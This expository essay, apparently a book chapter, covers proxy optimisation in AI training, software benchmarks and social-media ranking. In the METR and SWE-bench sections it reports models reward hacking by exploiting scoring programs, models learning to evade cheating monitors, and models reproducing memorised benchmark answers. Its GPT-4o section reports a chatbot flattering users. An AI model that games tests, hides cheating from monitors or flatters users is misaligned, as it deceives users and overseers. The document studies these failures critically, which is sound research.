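Neth uses the example to argue that the compactness condition is too weak in one respect. The condition holds here, yet optimising from (2, 2) leaves people better off, because y cannot fall below zero. If y could go as low as −10, the same process would end with a true value of about −5.7. So the theorem shows that optimising a proxy would be harmful if things could get bad enough, but that may not be possible.

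The compactness condition is also too strong, because it excludes any true value with a lower bound. Neth maps x + y to values between 0 and 1, keeping their order. The even split is still best, and optimising the proxy still leads away from it. But every feasible state is now at or above the lower bound, so the set of such states is unbounded and compactness fails. It would be odd if proxies were harmless whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get.

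Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy never ends in the best state. Actual Balance requires that some missing feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they were at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but fails from (2, 2), because the best state with y = 0 is worth 4.25, which is less than the value of (3, 3) but not less than that of (2, 2).

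Actual Balance is the more useful condition because people can argue about it in a particular case. It requires only a ranking of states, not exact values. It is plausible that no number of passed tests would make up for unreadable code in a program that a team will maintain for ten years, but this is implausible for a script that someone will run once and delete.

Neth's framework also roughly estimates the value of better measurement. In the example, the best state is worth about 2.4 more than the state that the proxy leads to, so measuring and optimising the true value is worthwhile if it takes resources worth less than that. However, both conditions describe only where optimisation ends, not how soon the decline begins, which a developer deciding when to stop training would most like to know.

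### Over-optimised reward models

Reward models learn from human judgements to score another model's outputs. In an early experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) optimised language models against proxy reward models and tracked how the true score changed during training. A fixed "gold" reward model, used in place of human judges, supplied the true score.

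They expressed the amount of optimisation as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, in this case the model's outputs before and after training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates the resulting curve. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in the true score is

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

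where α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The slope of this curve is α − β − β × log d. It reaches zero where log d = α/β − 1, and from there the true score declines. The whole gain has disappeared where log d = α/β, which is e, or about 2.7, times as far from the starting point. By then the trained model is no better on the true score than the original.

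The 2024 paper found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted those data well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation. Correcting for the length of answers, an easy feature to exploit, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

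Gao and colleagues noted that their curves look very similar to those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy examples, but a similar shape does not prove a common cause. Because the gold reward model is itself a model, the curves also do not directly show how people's opinions would have changed. The peak is hard to predict, too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear law for its effect. The finding is relevant wherever the reward imitates human approval, including in chatbots that learn from user ratings.

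### Models that cheat on their tasks

The program that scores a model's code is only a proxy for a solved problem, and a model that can act on a computer may find ways to raise the score without solving the problem. This risk remains even though tests may seem safer than reward models because they give a definite result and don't require guessing what people would like.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave several models automatically scored tasks in software development and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from more than one developer sometimes got high scores by exploiting the scoring or the set-up of the task instead of solving the problem. Scoring well through behaviour the designers did not want is called reward hacking. METR's tests did not reward the models, so the behaviour is evidence of what they had learned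 in earlier training.

Most of METR's examples came from o3, an OpenAI model. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a set of tasks called HCAST. On a second set, RE-Bench, it cheated more than 43 times as often, or in roughly 30% of runs, and on one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference between the two sets may be because the model could read the entire scoring program in RE-Bench, but the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the model worked through different software.

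These rates are probably underestimates. For RE-Bench, METR's staff looked for implausibly high scores and then read every run of the tasks where they had found cheating. For HCAST, where scores have a ceiling, they had another AI model flag suspicious runs and checked those by hand. When they tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, each missed cases that the other caught.

Some of this cheating occurs even though the model can recognise that the user does not want it. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably judged its actions to be what the user wanted. METR also tested four different additions to the prompt for one task, running each 20 times. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no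 difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, the model planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that this scenario was contrived and that the model may have recognised this.

The people who attempted METR's tasks for comparison could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. This fits the earlier point that employees can do what an employer hopes for even when they aren't paid for it.

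METR considered the direct harm small, because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways and o3 described openly what it was doing. It was more concerned that, if cheating earns a high reward, training may favour models that are willing to deceive over models that do what their users intend. METR did not test this argument.

### Passing code that maintainers reject

Even when a model doesn't cheat, its code can pass the tests and still be unusable. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that developers long used to report progress in programming. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and writes a change without seeing the tests. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

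In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. The changes addressed 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code, and METR told them to overlook missing tests.

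Maintainers can also disagree with earlier decisions, so METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this correction, the average score from the automated tests was about 24 percentage points higher than the score from maintainers. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half the changes that passed the tests.

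Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which the tests do not measure. Other rejected changes broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem, so the tests also measured correctness incompletely. The models may be capable of better work, since each had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. METR also found some signs that the models' acceptance rate with maintainers was rising more slowly than their pass rate on the tests. This difference largely disappeared when METR counted only the models that led the field at their release, so it is weak evidence of a growing gap.

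The tests also made the opposite mistake and rejected correct code. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a working solution with a different name failed.
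- In 26, the tests were too wide and covered things the description had not asked for. One description explained a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 7 had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of all 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit checked only the hard ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated only 5% to 10%. Its page on *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

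OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers, because the problems come from public projects and developers use public code for training. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of the problem or its human-written solution. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A model that has memorized the function name the tests require can pass when a better programmer would fail. The best score had by then risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

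The replacement benchmark had similar problems. OpenAI audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after the best models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, five for each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The reviewers found tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements, and tests so thin that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers considered thin tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

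Both kinds of mistake matter more when developers use the tests as a training reward than when they use them to compare models. In training, a test that checks too little rewards unfinished work, and an overly strict test punishes correct work and rewards guessing what the test's author had in mind. According to OpenAI, many of the faults arose because programmers had written the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues that the model never sees.

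### Grading code as a maintainer would

A more ambitious approach is to ask directly whether a maintainer would accept the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each task.

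Ordinary tests are only one part of the grading. If a solution uses different function names from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to fit, which addresses the naming problem OpenAI had found. The model being graded must also write its own tests, which must fail on the old code, because a test that passes before the repair cannot detect the bug. Other checks limit which files a change may touch, and a language model judges whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

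One task shows what these checks add. The model had to write a single function to print all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is currently the same as if every line went through the function. But if a programmer later changes the function, say to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. No test of the program's current behaviour can detect this problem, which the maintainer had made grounds for rejection.

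FrontierCode also produces a single score, but calculates it differently from the weighted sum on the support line. The maintainer decides which criteria are blockers, which a change must meet to be accepted, and which are desirable extras. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Code that met 90% of the criteria by weight but broke an existing feature would score 0.9 under a plain weighted sum but 0 here, so good style can't make up for broken code.

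Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version from October, which draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. The main addition is thoroughness, meaning requirements a careful programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the task description mentions a fault in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same fault, the model should repair both.

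| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Models that scored almost equally on version 1.1 were far apart on version 2.0. SWE-2, for example, went from 4.6 points behind the leader to 21.6. Some models may have learned to satisfy the older criteria without becoming thorough programmers, but the scores aren't enough to show this because the new tasks are also larger. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and a weaker model might have more trouble with a larger task.

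Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they do not end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI's page on *FrontierCode 1.1* is marked "Not enough info". A maintainer's approval also does not guarantee good code. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had originally accepted, and in one case an AI agent found a security hole in the accepted code.

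### Whether better tests close the gap or move it

Better tests have partly closed the gap. FrontierCode catches the badly built warning function, which a test of behaviour would miss, and it can accept a correct solution with an unexpected name. Before a task is used, its author tries to write a wrong solution that passes, and then a valid one that fails. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false positive rate (the rate at which wrong solutions pass) is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

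But these results come from a benchmark that developers use to compare models. If developers trained models on the same criteria, including the style grades given by a language model, the training would push the models to meet those criteria with as little effort as possible. METR expects something like reward hacking there too, with models learning to convince the grading model instead of doing what the user wanted.

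METR similarly warns about using a monitor to lower the reward whenever it detects cheating, because models are still rewarded for any cheating it misses. METR cites experiments in which models under strong pressure learned to evade the monitor. Observed cheating could then fall to zero while actual cheating continued, and developers would lose the frank descriptions that made o3's behaviour easy to notice. METR prefers to use the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and fix them, which removes the benefit of exploiting them in later attempts. This takes more work and only helps with weaknesses that somebody finds.

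The theory also supports revising the tests repeatedly over searching for one perfect test. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the true value gained for each unit of resources spent on it. In Neth's example, the two features are equally sensitive at (3, 3). At (4, 2), a small amount of resources adds four times as much value when spent on y as on x, so this would be the time to change the proxy from x to y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps choosing the most sensitive attributes can secure steady improvement, provided that the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The move from testing behaviour to testing style and thoroughness looks much like such a change of proxy, because once most models could pass the tests, further gains in passing them were worth less than gains in the qualities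 the tests had ignored.

Neth objects that this remedy assumes away the original difficulty. To know which attribute is most sensitive, someone must be able to measure every attribute and the true value, and a person who could do that would hardly need a proxy. This is a strong objection to the proof. It has less force in software, because maintainers can recognise bad code when they read it, even though they can't read millions of attempts during training.

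Neth suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and looking for a better one. On this view, it is often reasonable to replace a benchmark that models have mastered, even if it looks like moving the goalposts, because the benchmark was only a proxy for ability. The method requires a way to tell whether the true value is rising or falling. A developer could have maintainers regularly review a random sample of a model's code, without using their verdicts in the reward, and could stop training when approvals fall while test scores continue to rise.

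This would probably catch a large decline but could easily miss a small one. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted, so individual verdicts are unreliable. With 100 reviews and an approval rate near one half, chance alone typically moves the result by about five percentage points. Detecting a change of two or three points would require well over a thousand reviews at each check.

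## Social-media feeds ranked by a weighted sum of engagement

Users of Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The company wants people to stay entertained and see advertisements, but that goal is too broad to determine which of two posts should come first. Engineers therefore rank posts by engagement, which means what a user does with a post, such as liking, commenting on or sharing it. Engagement is easy to record, but it comes in many kinds, so someone has to decide how much weight to give a comment compared with a like.

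### From predictions to an order

The software first removes clearly illegal posts and gathers a set of candidates for each user. Models trained on past behaviour then predict how likely that user is to take each action on each candidate. A ranking program multiplies every probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Training makes the probabilities accurate, but people choose the weights. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that Twitter stored its weights separately from the code because it needed to adjust them often.

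Take two invented posts, a friend's baby photo and an angry post about politics.

| Action | Weight | Baby photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Comment | 5 | 2% | 6% |
| Share | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Hide | −10 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Score | | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The photo comes first. If managers want more conversation and raise the weight on comments from 5 to 15, the photo's score rises to 0.64 and the political post's to 0.90. The political post now ranks first, although the user's tastes and the predictions haven't changed. The order reverses when the weight on comments passes 8.5. To put the photo back on top without lowering that weight, managers would have to raise the penalty for hiding a post from 10 to about 24. The formula also counts "congratulations to you both" and "people like you disgust me" as one comment each.

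Real weights can be just as lopsided. In March 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula. In the version that NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics describes in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. Documentation quoted by Social Media Today gives an ordinary reply 13.5 instead. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a newer version of X's system that predicts about sixty actions, but still multiplies and adds. (Platforms use similar predictions to decide who sees an advertisement.)

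### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before, and its data scientists never fully worked out why. In January 2018 the company announced that it would rank posts by how much "meaningful social interaction", or MSI, they were likely to produce. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as more connection with people and less consumption of media in isolation. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that research had found passive viewing worse for well-being than contact with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site.

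Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to report that Facebook also had a less public goal, which was to reverse the decline in comments and get people to write more posts of their own. The two goals do not have to conflict. An employee argued in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

The weights became public in 2021, when the former employee Frances Haugen gave internal documents to regulators and Congress. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the values for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15 (Hagey and Horwitz give 30), and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment could count as significant if it had about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the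 points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger could therefore earn a post 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while a like from the same stranger would earn it 0.3.

Facebook's staff had a little over a month to settle these weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and the answers suggested that who gave the feedback mattered more than what form it took. They also used experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments to predict how many new posts the recipients would write. The experiments measured what keeps people posting, which fits the second goal better than the first. Many people in the surveys placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet even a reshare without text got five times the weight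 of a like. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. According to a research note from November 2019, it increased interactions, daily users and revenue during 2018. The note also lists an increase in time spent viewing the feed, but Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The results also varied by country. In India the change reduced the number of daily users on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries.

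Other internal research was less encouraging. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. One memo found that people considered posts from close connections more meaningful, as the company had hoped, but that the effects of giving comments and reshares extra weight outweighed this benefit. Researchers noted that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In November 2018 a researcher found that links to the online publisher BuzzFeed, and to 13 other popular publishers, got more clicks when the comments under them were negative.

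People who wrote posts also adapted to the weights. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to shift from half negative posts to 80% negative. This is close to what Hennessy and Goodhart's model predicts when people can alter the features that a formula rewards. But the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and a party has an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for its tone.

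The weight on angry reactions was the easiest part to fix. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), Facebook had counted every reaction emoji as five likes since 2017, on the theory that posts that prompted many reactions kept people more engaged. The company later cut the weight on "angry" to 1.5 and in September 2020 announced a cut to zero. A July 2020 planning document shows that the team had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

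Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objects that the "five points for anger" headline is misleading, because "love" and "haha" had the same weight. Facebook rewarded strong reactions in general, including anger, but nobody there set out to reward anger specifically. Setting the anger emoji's weight to zero could therefore have only a limited effect, because an angry comment was still worth up to 30 points.

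Facebook, now called Meta, disputes much of this account. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested three strengths of it before launch and kept refining it. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why a dedicated team looks for such problems. Andy Stone, another spokesperson, said that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Stone is surely right, and the leaked research does not measure how much the change added to those divisions. It is much better evidence for the narrower claim that Facebook's staff found that the new score rewarded posts many users liked less.

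### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Outside researchers can't change a platform's weights, but they can compare its ranking with a simple alternative. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being shown which list each came from.

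The second list matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone's feed may be full of angry tweets simply because they follow angry people. Comparing the feed with the latest tweets from the same accounts controls for that choice.

Milli and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological list vary. A positive number means the value was higher in the engagement ranking.

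| Participants' ratings | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If ratings of anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the engagement ranking angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological list. The political tweets in the engagement ranking were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and worsened readers' opinion of their political opponents by 0.17.

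The last row of the table matters most for choosing an objective. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. But users were only slightly more satisfied with the tweets it selected overall, and they wanted its political tweets less than those they would have seen in chronological order. So for politics at least, what people react to is a poor proxy for what they say they want. The ranking did also make readers feel slightly happier.

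Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This list had less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

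When the researchers broke ties by preferring less hostile tweets, hostility to opponents also fell, and the list no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. This tie-break amounts to a third goal, which the users had not asked for and someone else had to choose.

The third list is more of a demonstration than a working system. It reused answers that participants had already given, whereas a platform would have to predict them from occasional surveys. It also had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it had little chance of finding civil posts from the other side. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time.

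A newer audit suggests how the weights contribute. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or care for others, and used a language model to label the values in the posts available to them. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation between people's values and what X's ranking promoted was −0.15. The latter correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

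People's likes and reposts agreed with their values, but their replies mostly did not, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X's formula weighted them up to 27 times as heavily as likes. At that maximum, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight if all the other actions were likes. This explanation is plausible but is based on 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues note that it still needs a causal test.

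Field experiments, which change what people see and measure the effects, have had more mixed results. Milli and colleagues cite one by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months. This is a reason to doubt that a feed quickly changes people's politics. In another experiment, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts further down people's Twitter feeds, and the users liked and shared posts as much as before, which suggests that a platform could show less hostility without losing much engagement.

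### Targets for time spent, as revealed in court

Court cases in 2026 made public some of the targets behind such formulas. In Los Angeles, a young woman known as Kaley sued Meta and Google, alleging that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. The broadcaster Al Jadeed reported that her lawyer produced emails from 2014 and 2015 containing goals to raise the time people spent on Meta's apps by more than 10%. Block and Sulkin (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning* that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, once made teenagers' total time on the app a company goal.

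More recent documents are harder to interpret. *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) describes a list of "milestones" from 2022, which projected that average time on Instagram would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that milestones are what the company expects to see if it does good work, and that it had replaced its old time goals with a focus on "utility and value". He also called time spent a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors such as TikTok. Although a forecast is not a target, a manager who has to explain a shortfall may treat it much like one.

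In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70% (CBS News, *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*). Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta argued that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The case concerned the design of the apps as a whole, so the verdict does not establish the effect of any particular weight.

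Forty-seven states had brought similar claims against Meta, which agreed in August to pay $17 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, that Meta designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of their well-being. Meta denies wrongdoing. According to The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*, users under 18 will have a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which a parent can change. They will also be able to make a feed without personalised ranking their default. Only 1.1% of teenagers used an earlier, voluntary limit, according to an internal document.

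The two-hour limit works like a blocker in FrontierCode, not like a weight: no amount of predicted engagement justifies a third hour.

### Deciding launches on several metrics

Companies can also apply limits to their own decisions. They tune a ranking to raise one score, but before releasing a new version to everyone, they test it on a random share of users and compare several measures between those users and the rest. The music service Spotify has published unusually detailed accounts of how it does this, though they are partly advertising because the company also offers its testing software to others.

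Spotify distinguishes success metrics, which a team wants to improve, from guardrail metrics, which it wants to avoid harming. The rule in Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* is to launch a change if it is significantly better on at least one success metric and significantly "non-inferior" on every guardrail. Non-inferior means the data rule out a loss larger than a margin the team chose in advance. Failing to detect harm isn't enough, because a very small test would rarely detect any. The median experiment at Spotify has two success metrics and four guardrails.

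Each additional success metric gives a useless change another chance to look good by luck. With two metrics and a 5% risk of error on each, the total risk is about 10%, so Spotify corrects for the number of success metrics. Guardrails add the risk of rejecting a harmless change, because a change has to pass all of them. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent guardrails, it has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing all four. Each guardrail test must therefore be more sensitive, which usually requires more users.

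It is hard to tell how often the guardrails make a difference. Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* attributes the withdrawal of 42% of experiments to guardrail losses, but Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* explains that the 42% also includes experiments in which the success metric did not improve. The share stopped by guardrails alone must be smaller, and Spotify does not give it. *What is a Guardrail Metric?* also says that a team may still launch after a guardrail loss if it decides the gain is worth it, so the limits are less strict in practice than in the published rule.

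Guardrails are good at catching a quick, measurable loss that a large gain elsewhere would hide in a weighted sum. In Facebook's case, a guardrail on how users rated their feeds might have stopped the 2018 change, or at least forced a discussion, if a short test had detected the drop in ratings that surveys found that summer.

But a company can also use the engagement score itself (MSI, at Facebook) as a guardrail, which then blocks fixes to the ranking that would lower engagement. In 2020 a Facebook team led by Anna Stepanov proposed removing the boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already done so for civic and health topics, where early tests had found that it reduced false content. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change, but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

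Guardrails on averages can also miss harm to small groups, as the support line's average did. If a company accepts a loss of up to 1% in user satisfaction, a change that lowers it by 20% among 2% of users can pass. Ten launches that each lower everyone's satisfaction by 0.4% can pass one by one, although together they lower it by almost 4%. A team could catch the first problem by testing important subgroups separately, and the second by keeping a small group of users on the old version for a year.

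Neither method would have detected what happened in Poland. A test compares users who have the new ranking with users who don't, but both groups read posts by the same parties. If a party writes angrier posts because of the new ranking, both groups see them, and the test finds little or no difference. To measure such an effect, a company would have to change the ranking for whole countries and compare them, which would give it only a few dozen cases. Facebook had some of what it needed for this comparison by September 2018, when its ranking in 11 countries relied less on MSI than elsewhere, but it had chosen those countries to win back users.

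## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

Social-media companies use people's reactions to rank posts written by others, but a chatbot company can use reactions to train the model that writes the answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version showed what researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

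### Several reward signals in one model

A chat model starts as a program that predicts text. Engineers first train it to imitate good answers written by people or by earlier models. They then train it with reinforcement learning, in which its answers are scored using several reward signals. OpenAI's report of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says these signals are meant to cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. According to the report, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

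*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked the new GPT-4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". Suppose the model had written two answers to this question during training, and they had received the following invented scores.

| Signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
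|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| User ratings | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and user ratings have a weight of w, the candid answer scores 0.3 − 0.5w more than the flattering one. It scores higher when w is below 0.6. Above that, training makes flattery more likely, even though the primary signal's scores for the two answers haven't changed.

Small changes can also add up. For example, engineers might separately test three training changes, each of which moves the balance by 0.12 towards the flattering answer. With any one of them, the candid answer still leads by 0.18, so each change looks harmless. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06.

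OpenAI's account of the April update is similar. The update combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not give the weights of the reward signals or explain what the primary signal measured.

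Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Employees gave them a simpler explanation, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Both explanations may be right. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so perhaps the change in April was to add a separate reward based on them.

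A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people tend to click it right after reading an answer, before they have tried its advice. Over-optimised reward models have a similar weakness.

### A release that the tests supported

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Results generally looked good both in offline tests, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts, and in an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers of this version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to return to it daily.

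The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and usage patterns, and a model trained to please users will probably do well on those measures. In Spotify's terms, OpenAI had success metrics but no guardrail for flattery. It ran no test for sycophancy before release, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

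Before each launch, experienced staff at OpenAI talk to the new model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language, and staff opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. Managers gave more weight to a set of good numbers than to these impressions, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

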